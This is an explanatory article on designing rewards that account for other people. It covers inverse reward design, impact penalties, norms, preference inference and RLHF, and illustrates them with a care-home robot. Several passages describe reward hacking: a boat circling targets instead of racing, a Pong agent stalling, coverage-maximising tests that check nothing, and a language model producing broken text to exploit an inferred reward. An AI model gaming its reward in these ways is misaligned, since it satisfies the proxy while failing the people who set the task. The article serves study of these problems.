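# Designing rewards that respect other people: learning from human feedback, inverse reward design, impact penalties and multi-objective rewards

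## What a written reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. The people who build the agent decide what earns reward and how much. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), lists the Go-playing system AlphaGo and language models that follow human instructions among the field's products.

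Most hand-written rewards describe a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. They seldom include terms for the people nearby, damage done along the way or local customs, and an agent that learns only from its reward has no other information about what matters. Some proposed remedies have the agent treat the written reward as incomplete evidence of what its designer wanted. Others train a reward on people's judgements, subtract a penalty for side effects, add a term for the welfare of others, or have the agent learn a community's norms from how its members react.

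### A robot with a tray

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar social rules, begins with a new worker's first day in a care home. The worker has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, and a robot in the same home would have to learn them too.

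Suppose the robot has to carry a tray across the common room. A short route takes 6 steps and passes between the seated residents and their television. A longer route behind the chairs takes 10 steps. The designer gives the robot 20 points for delivering the tray and subtracts 1 point for every step.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, divides time into discrete steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state* (here, where the robot is and whether it still holds the tray), and selects an *action* (a move in some direction). It then receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The penalty of 1 per step is common, and the textbook uses it to make a robot leave a maze quickly.

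The agent's aim is the largest total over time, and not the largest next reward. That total is the *return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally, which is the simplest choice for an errand this short. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. Nothing in the common room is random, so the value of the starting point is the return of the route taken, which is 20 − 6 = 14 for the short route and 20 − 10 = 10 for the long one. Halfway along the short route, with three steps to go, the value is 17.

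A learning algorithm that works as intended will therefore settle on the short route, which scores 4 more than the long one. Raising the delivery reward from 20 to 200 would not affect the choice, because both routes earn it. A penalty of 3 for crossing in front of the television would leave the short route at 11, still ahead. A penalty of 5 would lower it to 9, and the robot would go round. A designer's method changes the robot's choice only if it lowers the short route's score, relative to the long route's, by more than 4.

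### The reward the designer wrote and the one the designer wanted

The textbook says it is critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and that they should convey what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program should earn reward for winning, not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose. This advice works well for chess but is less helpful in a care home, where much of what the residents care about is how the tray arrives.

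The *true reward* is the function that would express what the designer wants, but nobody has written it down in full. The *proxy reward* is the function the agent receives, whether written by hand or fitted to data. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap with a designer who builds a robot to drive over grass and dirt. Her reward favours dirt over grass and omits lava, because she never expected any. The proxy produces the behaviour she wants on grass and dirt, but where there is lava, the robot may drive straight into it. In the common room, the proxy reward values the routes at 14 and 10, while the true reward would also subtract something for spoiling the residents' programme. If it subtracts more than 4, the route with the higher proxy reward is the wrong one.

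Two ways a proxy reward can fail are side effects and reward hacking. A *side effect* is a change the agent makes to the world that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. *Reward hacking* is scoring highly on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. When OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points, the boat circled around a group of targets collecting points and never finished the race. The boat failed at its task, while the robot still moved the box across the room. The two categories can overlap, though, because a robot that breaks enough vases also does badly on the true reward while its proxy score stays high.

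Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy return lowers the expected true return. Very few proxies meet this definition. The expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a policy can be pictured as a point in space and a reward as a direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some move goes up along one and down along the other. When the agent can choose any policy, including those that mix actions at random, the only exceptions are when one of the rewards is constant or when both rank all policies in the same order. The result shows that a harmful improvement exists for every other proxy, but it doesn't show that training will find it. With a small, fixed set of policies, other unhackable proxies do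 exist. For example, if the care-home robot could choose only between its two routes, its proxy would be unhackable as long as the true penalty for crossing was 4 or less.

### Why an omission amounts to indifference

A reward adds up the things it mentions and gives everything else a weight of zero, as a designer would for something that did not matter. Amodei and colleagues therefore describe an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment as implicitly expressing indifference to the rest. They conclude that the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage. The residents' annoyance has no effect on the robot's return, so the robot would cross in front of thirty people as readily as one to save a single step.

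*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an agent can actively reduce the things its reward omits, which is worse than neglecting them. In the paper's model, everything a person values draws on some limited resource, and the agent's reward covers only some of those things. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, everything the reward omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted item were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource on a rewarded item, and raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

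Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Attention is finite, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and earns reward only for the first two, which are easier to measure. As it shifts resources towards them, the total can at first rise, reaching 20 if all four are at 5. But the system earns more reward by continuing past that point, until the first two stand at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than the original 16. The model assumes that the agent optimises to the end and that the valued things compete. Some omissions in real settings are harmless because neither assumption holds. In the common room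 there is clearly competition, since the robot saves its four steps by making things worse for the residents.

A longer reward can protect a vase that the designer has already thought of, but it is hard to list everything that needs protecting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people to the list, and describes writing out all such constraints by hand as laborious and brittle. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give a more general explanation from the economics of contracts. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some terms can't be stated in a way that anyone could check. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday does not mention hurricanes. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine,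 predictable, and largely unavoidable".

People still manage with incomplete contracts because law and culture supply the missing terms. A worker paid to move boxes will walk round a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention it. The robot is given only the written instruction to move boxes, without the terms that law and culture would add.

### Three jobs for a pro-social reward

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the world as it stands partly reflects what people prefer, and disturbing it at random is more likely to make it worse. But they thought designers really care about avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the one whose goal the agent serves. They wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and it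 is attractive because a designer can attempt it without first finding out what everybody wants.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) took the remark as a reason to drop the stand-in and have the agent directly weigh other people's well-being and their continued ability to act. They pointed out that a single change may be good for one person and bad for another, a difference that counting changes cannot capture.

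The word "pro-social" covers at least three tasks. The first is giving weight to other people's interests, which requires some estimate of what they value. The second is avoiding damage that nobody thought to mention, which requires a general measure of change but no knowledge of who would object to it. The third is following a community's norms, which requires knowing what that community accepts.

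The three can lead to different judgments of the same six steps. Walking past the television leaves the room unchanged, so it would score zero on a measure of lasting damage. A robot that gave weight to the residents' interests would go round while they were watching and cut across once they had fallen asleep. If the custom of the home is that nobody walks there at all, a robot that followed it would go round even while they slept.

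### Norms, sanctions and silly rules

A *norm* is a community's classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, enforced by sanctions. Li and colleagues stress that whether behaviour is acceptable is separate from whether it is physically possible. The robot can cross in front of the television, but people will react if it does.

A *sanction* is a reaction that marks behaviour as unacceptable. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues count mockery, criticism, refusal to cooperate and expulsion from the group among sanctions. They put particular weight on punishment by third parties, who were not wronged themselves but respond because the group classes the act as wrong. Third-party punishment distinguishes a norm from a private grievance. If the other residents also tut when the robot blocks one resident's view, and would do so on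 anyone's behalf, the home has a norm and not just one resident with a preference.

Sutton and Barto suggest in passing in their textbook that one might give a robot negative reward when somebody yells at it, which would make a sanction part of the return. Most sanctions are much quieter. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note that people commonly enforce norms through silence, avoidance or withdrawal, and that these reactions often don't show which rule someone has broken. They also describe norms as extremely dense, meaning that a community classifies almost everything its members do, and "you may read what you like" is as much a norm as a ban on certain books.

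Many of these norms don't protect anyone. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. A *silly rule* is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code. People who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply, and the label isn't a judgement on them.

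Their main example comes from ethnographers' work among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and carry far more arrows than they need. In one season they took 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used only nine of them. An AI system that learned arrow-making but kept only the steps that help an arrow fly would drop much of this. It would then be like the one man in the village who makes his arrows differently, overlong and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest.

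Silly rules may also benefit the group as a whole. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield simulated groups of 100 agents, each deciding whether to remain in a group without knowing how many of the others would punish violations. The agents gained nothing directly from an encounter under a silly rule, but they learned whether a bystander would punish violations. Groups with many silly rules held together better after a false alarm about enforcement, and broke up sooner when enforcement really had failed and membership was no longer worth having. These results depended on the rules being only a small burden to uphold. When the burden was larger, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. The simulation cannot establish why the Awá smoke their feathers, but it gives a designer some reason not to treat such rules as noise.

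Harm and norm-breaking are thus separate questions, and all four combinations can occur in one care home.

| | Harms someone | Harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a norm | Taking away a resident's plate before the resident has finished eating | Parking in the chair that everyone keeps free for a resident who is away for the week |
| Breaks no norm | Recharging at night with a hum that keeps a light sleeper awake, in a home that has never had a robot | Delivering the tray by the long route |

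New machines are likely to produce cases like the humming charger, since a community cannot already have a view on behaviour it has never met. The empty chair is harder to classify, because one could argue that people who see the robot parked there will be offended and that offence is a harm like any other. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield accept that a breach may offend onlookers but do not count this as a direct material effect. Even if a designer did count it, the robot could not predict the offence without already knowing the norm. Without that knowledge, and with the television off, a term for the residents' welfare would subtract nothing from the short route's 14 points, so the robot would cross.

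## Treating the written reward as evidence

Suppose the designer tested the care-home robot in an empty common room. The robot delivered the tray by the short route, which satisfied her, and she wrote no term for residents because there were none to disturb. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method called *inverse reward design* (IRD) that takes the test environment into account. A robot using IRD would treat the written reward as evidence, produced in that environment, about what the designer wants, and infer from it a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

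### From the proxy back to the true reward

IRD describes each *trajectory*, or complete path the robot could take, by a list of *features* φ, such as the number of steps and whether the robot disturbed anyone. A reward gives each feature a weight, and a trajectory earns the weighted sum w·φ, where w is the list of weights. The care-home designer has written weights for delivery and for steps, but the true weight on disturbing residents is unknown.

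The inference starts from a model of how the designer works. She has true weights w* in mind and chooses proxy weights w̃ by looking at how the robot would behave in the training environment. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces there, the model is

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and w*·φ̃ is the expected true reward of the behaviour. So the better the robot behaves under a proxy in training, the more likely the designer is to choose that proxy. β sets how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any proxy, and at a very high β she almost always writes the best one.

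Bayes' theorem turns this round, from the proxy to the true weights:

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of the weights before the robot has seen the proxy, and the result is the *posterior*. The normalising constant, Z(w), adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) cancels any bonus that every trajectory earns, so the inference doesn't favour weights just because they give a lot of reward to everything.

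In the empty room no behaviour disturbs anyone, so the weight on disturbance multiplies zero in every term and also cancels. Weights of 0, −2 and −8 remain as likely as they were before. Suppose instead that the designer had tested the robot with residents present, and could write either her actual reward or one with a penalty of 5 for disturbance, which would have made the robot take the long route. With a true weight of −8, the short route is worth 6 to her and the long one 10, so at β = 1 she would have left out the penalty only about 2% of the time. With weights of 0 and −2, she would have left it out 98% and 88% of the time. If the three weights were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probabilities of 0, −2 and −8 would be 52%, 47% and 1%, so the same written reward would be strong evidence against a serious objection to disturbance.

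Computing Z(w) is the hard part, because each term requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do under a different proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the terms for only a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which existing methods for learning from demonstrations can handle. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

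### Planning with several possible rewards

The robot now enters the occupied common room with three equally likely weights.

| Weight on "disturbs residents" | Value of the short route | Value of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| −2 | 12 | 10 |
| −8 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 10.67 | 10 |
| Worst case | 6 | 10 |

A planner that maximises expected value takes the short route, because the average weight of −3.33 falls just short of the 4 points needed to change its choice. A planner that judges each route by its worst case goes round. Maximising the average over many rewards is the same as maximising one averaged reward, so an expected-value planner ignores how uncertain the robot is. Protecting the residents therefore requires both inference and *risk-averse planning*, which counts uncertainty against a route.

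*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supports the expected-value planner by proving that when a robot can learn nothing more about a person's reward, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible. But the proof assumes the robot's prior is correct, and a prior over unforeseen harms is mostly guesswork. If the list had contained −12 instead of −8, the short route would have averaged 9.33 and the expected-value planner would have gone round too.

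Caution can also make the robot miss a better route. Some residents might enjoy a visit from the robot, which would make the true weight +3 and the short route worth 17. Adding this possibility to the list raises the short route's average to 12.25 but leaves its worst case at 6. The worst-case planner still takes the longer route, and if the residents would have liked the visit, it gives up 7 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot of this kind avoids an unforeseen pot of gold just as it avoids lava. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an analysis of when a robot should let a person shut it down, likewise found that making a robot more uncertain than necessary lowers the value it produces.

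Another problem with worst-case planning is that its answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose the robot's software recorded "leaves residents undisturbed" instead of "disturbs residents". The same three possibilities would then appear as bonuses of 0, 2 and 8 for the long route. The short route would be worth 14 in every case, and the long route 10, 12 or 18. Because the long route's worst case is 10, the worst-case planner would now cross in front of the television, although nobody's preferences have changed. The expected-value planner is unaffected, since the short route still leads by 0.67 on average.

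To prevent this, the planner has to measure each possible reward against a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. If the starting position counts as zero under every candidate reward, the robot tends to stay there when the candidates disagree strongly. If the typical behaviour from training counts as zero, the robot falls back on that behaviour. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward. Training behaviour worked best in their trials, probably because the test environments closely resembled the training ones. In the common room, using training behaviour as the reference would restore the cautious answer, because the robot disturbed nobody during training and any disturbance would be a departure from that.

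Recent work builds similar caution into training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate closely enough with the true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

### The Lavaland experiments

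Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid of cells containing dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared robots that took the proxy literally with robots that combined IRD and worst-case planning, measuring the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

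Two of the four conditions were deliberately easy, because the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In one, lava appeared for the first time in the test. The other imitated reward hacking. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The proxy relied on one sensor, but a reward relying on the other would have produced the same training behaviour, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

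In the two harder conditions, the robot had no feature for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted the reward as a linear function of those 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, they trained a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels.

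The IRD robots largely avoided lava when they had terrain features, and the results for raw observations followed the same pattern. Many linear formulas fitted the three known terrains equally well but differed on lava, so the cautious planner avoided it. Every method did worse with classifier features. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of its three labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one cell a target. The inference was also harder, because the robot's training behaviour depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. IRD had to both find a linear reward that would reproduce this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

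These results show that the method can work when the designer has overlooked something that looks new to the robot. They do not show how much useful behaviour the robot loses by being cautious, since a robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. The researchers also simulated the designers, using proxy rewards that they chose or drew at random.

### Asking the designer

A robot that can identify where it is uncertain about the reward can ask the designer, which may be less limiting than always avoiding the unfamiliar. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) breaks the writing of a reward into a series of small questions. The designer answers each one by choosing from a few candidate rewards, and an IRD update follows every answer.

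Active Inverse Reward Design gives the example of an assistant that buys flights for a designer called Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight from the training list, a nonstop one for $7. She never notices that her reward ignores overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chooses one. Standard IRD cannot help, since her finished reward shows only that the $7 flight was best. The active version offers her two rewards that are both wrong, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

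The program picks the question it expects to be most informative about the true reward. A good question is one that Alice could answer reliably but whose answer the program cannot predict, so the program avoids pairs she would choose between at random. In some questions, Alice chooses from a short list of complete rewards. In others, she sets the weights of one or two features while the rest stay fixed, perhaps by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

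Mindermann and colleagues tested the approach on simulated designers, in the flight problem and in a navigation task, with 20 questions per run. They measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses in new environments because it does not know the true reward. Large questions did better at first, but after as few as five rounds, small ones led to lower regret than full IRD, even when the program chose them at random. Choosing informative questions lowered regret further. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a hand-written reward and corrects it only where people's comparisons show that it scores bad behaviour too highly.

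One informative answer from the designer would be enough to change the care-home robot's route. Suppose the designer watches the robot in an occupied room and chooses the reward with the penalty of 5. With the same β of 1 and the same three weights, the probability of −8 rises to about 88%. The short route is then worth 6.8 on average, so even the expected-value planner takes the longer route. But the question is useful only if there are residents in the room, so somebody still has to think of testing the robot with people present. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, because rewards that differ only on that feature produce identical behaviour there.

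### Demonstrations and the state of a room

Written rewards are one of several kinds of evidence about what people want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which is older than IRD, infers a reward from a person's behaviour. If care workers always carry trays behind the chairs, a robot can conclude that something makes the extra four steps worthwhile. As with IRD, many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a worker would take the longer route whether the weight on disturbance was −5 or −50.

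*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, addresses two problems with plain IRL. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. The second is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task well, as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, the person and the robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is, so the robot aims to maximise the person's reward and the person has a reason to teach it.

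In their example, a person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose only 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn rewards, demonstrations designed to teach also led to less regret than expert demonstrations.

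The game assumes that people know their own reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that users are often unaware of many of their preferences, and may find it easier to reveal them through choices. The game is also computationally hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable, including a cooking task in which the cooperative pair did better than standard IRL. It still described real-world problems as far off.

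People also leave evidence of their preferences when they aren't demonstrating anything. If a room contains an unbroken vase that someone could easily have knocked over, the people who use the room have probably been avoiding the vase. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. For each candidate reward, the algorithm considers how a person with that reward might have acted before the robot arrived, and calculates how likely those actions were to leave the room as the robot found it. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer wrote.

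In small grid worlds, this robot avoided a vase and a toy train that its written reward did not mention. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. The robot inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, and put in the remaining battery when the power ran low. Under impact penalties, which discourage change in general, this helpful act counted as a side effect. But the penalties protected a vase that stood far from the owner's usual path, while the inferring robot broke it. The owner would never have gone near that vase, so the fact that it was intact didn't show whether she cared about it. When the robot did not assume it knew where she had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and left it alone.

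The algorithm needed a complete model of the environment and hand-written features. It also added together two rewards that tend to conflict, since one rewards leaving things as they are and the other rewards changing them. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed some of the requirements by learning to simulate backwards from the observed state. Its method performed fairly well on simulated robot tasks using a small number of states, but the paper concluded that such evidence cannot completely replace other information about the reward.

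Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers nearly all of these cases. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to some robot behaviour. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × the reward of the corresponding behaviour). In IRD, the options are the rewards a designer could have written. The care home might supply several kinds of evidence.

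| What the robot observes | What people could have done instead | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The written reward | Written a different one | The resulting behaviour was good enough in the training room |
| A worker carries a tray behind the chairs | Taken any other route | Going round is worth four extra steps |
| A worker switches the robot off as it nears the television | Let it carry on | Stopping there is better than crossing |
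| The carpet is worn behind the chairs and fresh in front | Walked in front of the television | People in the home avoid crossing there |

If the observations are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. When Jeon and colleagues let a program choose what kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons between trajectories were better for refining the result. They also warned that the robot can be wrong about what the options were. If a wheelchair was blocking the way past the television, the worker had to go round the chairs, and a robot that didn't know this would learn a preference the worker never expressed. They noted that a robot with a bad enough model of people could end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

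### Language models and prompts

Researchers have since applied this kind of inference to language models, whose training leaves them with objectives that nobody wrote down. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to produce less toxic text. They gave both versions the same prompts and treated each pair of completions as evidence of what the less toxic version had been trained to prefer. They inferred a posterior over rewards in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They could check the result because the reward used in training was a known toxicity classifier.

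The posterior narrowed with every round, and the inferred reward varied most on texts unlike those used for the inference. The researchers then trained the original model on the posterior's average reward. After the first round, many different rewards still fitted the data, and the model trained on that round's average hacked the reward by producing repetitive, broken-off text with few toxic words. Training on the averages from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed coherent. The expected-value planner had the same weakness, which more evidence corrected here. But someone auditing a model with an unknown objective would have no classifier to check the inferred reward against, and a narrow posterior can still be wrong. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the reward behind a tuned language model in a similar way, also acknowledges that several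 rewards can lead to the same policy.

People who use AI agents usually write the objective as a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) calls a prompt a "lossy projection" of what the user intends. In the paper, the prompt is the proxy reward, the intent is the true reward, and the difference includes everything the user assumed or rejected without saying so. An agent told to maximise test coverage, for example, may write tests that run every line of a program and check nothing. Belenky and colleagues draw this parallel between prompts and proxy rewards but do not try to infer the user's intent. The formula of Jeon and colleagues suggests that an agent might begin to infer it by asking what else the user could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a user who wanted that would have said so.

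### What this leaves open for norms

IRD can find the true reward only if it is among the candidates. A robot whose features record steps, deliveries and disturbances cannot represent "the chair that everyone keeps free", so no amount of evidence would lead it to that rule. IRD may also assign high probability to a wrong answer. When Mindermann and colleagues had their program assume a linear reward but the true reward was nonlinear, the program ended up with little uncertainty and high regret.

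Richer features would solve only part of this problem. The robots in Lavaland were cautious because lava did not resemble anything from training, but a chair that is subject to a custom looks like any other chair. Suppose the chair stood in the empty training room, and the designer saw nothing wrong when the robot parked in it. The robot would count that as evidence that parking there is acceptable. IRD protects against situations the designer never considered, but here she considered the situation without knowing the custom.

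The posterior also describes what only one person, the designer, wants. It reflects the wishes of the people who live in the home only as far as she considers them. Worn carpets and the routes people take can provide evidence about other people's preferences, but the basic formula still attributes all of it to a single reward. Jeon and colleagues describe how to combine several people's preferences ethically as an open problem. A worn carpet also doesn't show whether anyone would object if the robot walked elsewhere, so it can't distinguish a norm from a habit.

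Finally, IRD assumes that a designer's mistakes are random. If she tests ten occupied rooms and watches only the tray each time, the robot will count ten separate confirmations that the residents do not mind being disturbed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limitation and planned to study designers who err consistently. Such errors are hard to identify because a designer who always forgets to penalise disturbance would write the same rewards as one who does not mind it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rational they are, unless one adds assumptions about what they ought to want.

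## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

A person may recognise a considerate delivery without being able to write down what makes it considerate. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this ability. People compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and a program uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how good people would judge a behaviour to be. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores. The method needs no hand-written reward or list of features. It can also draw on the judgement of many people, including the care home's residents, while inverse reward design relies only on the designer's.

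### From choices to numbers

Most versions ask people which of two behaviours is better, not how good each one is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To turn the choices into rewards, they used a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

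P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviours, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts a difference of any size into a probability. Under this model, people choose A half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The model is also the general choice formula from inverse reward design, with two options and β set to 1.

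The reward model is usually a neural network, and a program adjusts it to minimise the *loss*

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

over all the comparisons collected. In each comparison, x is the situation (for a chatbot, the user's prompt), y₁ is the behaviour the person chose and y₂ is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the model gives the chosen behaviour a clearly higher reward. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

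Suppose the care-home designer shows 100 people the robot's two routes through the occupied common room and asks which is more considerate. If 80 choose the long route, the best fit makes σ(difference) equal to 0.8, so the difference is ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. She adds this to the written reward as a bonus for the long route. The long route's total rises from 10 to 11.39, but the short route still earns 14, so the robot crosses in front of the television. To change the robot's choice, she would have to multiply the bonus by more than about 2.9.

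| Raters out of 100 who choose the long route | Fitted difference | Long route's total | Multiplier needed to beat 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.41 | 10.41 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 1.39 | 11.39 | 2.9 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 12.94 | 1.4 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 14.60 | 0.9 |

The comparisons don't determine what multiplier she should use. The fitted difference measures how reliably people choose one route over the other, while the written reward counts steps. If 99 of 100 raters preferred the long route only slightly, the model would still give it a large bonus. If all 100 agreed, the best-fitting difference would be infinite. The multiplier also depends on what the model assumes about raters' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the same 80 votes give a difference of ln 5, or 1.61, and the multiplier needed falls to 2.5.

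To find an exchange rate, the designer could instead show people detours of various lengths and ask which delivery is better overall, counting the delay. If they were evenly split when the detour added 9 steps, leaving the residents undisturbed would be worth about 9 points. But she would be relying on the raters to know how much the residents mind.

### Training on the fitted reward

Once it has a reward model, the agent can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. Versions for language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The new policy π maximises the average of

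r(x, y) − κ log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

where π₀ is the starting policy, π(y given x) is the probability of behaviour y in situation x, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers often write κ as β.) The logarithm is zero for a behaviour that is as likely as before. If the new policy makes a behaviour ten times as likely, that behaviour costs 2.3κ. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on behaviour like that which people compared, and an agent that strays too far can exploit its errors.

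The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y given x) ∝ π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/κ)

Suppose the robot starts out taking the short route 90% of the time, and trains only on the fitted difference of 1.39. With κ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the long route by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, so the robot takes it 31% of the time. With κ = 0.5, the odds rise to 16:9 and the robot takes it 64% of the time. A strong drift penalty therefore keeps the robot close to its starting behavior, even where that behavior is bad.

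As the agent changes, it starts doing things that nobody has compared, so Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. To choose new clips for people to compare, they fitted several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

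### From simulated robots to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues showed that the method needed few enough judgements to be practical. Their raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. With 700 comparisons, agents that never saw the true reward nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced mixed results. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

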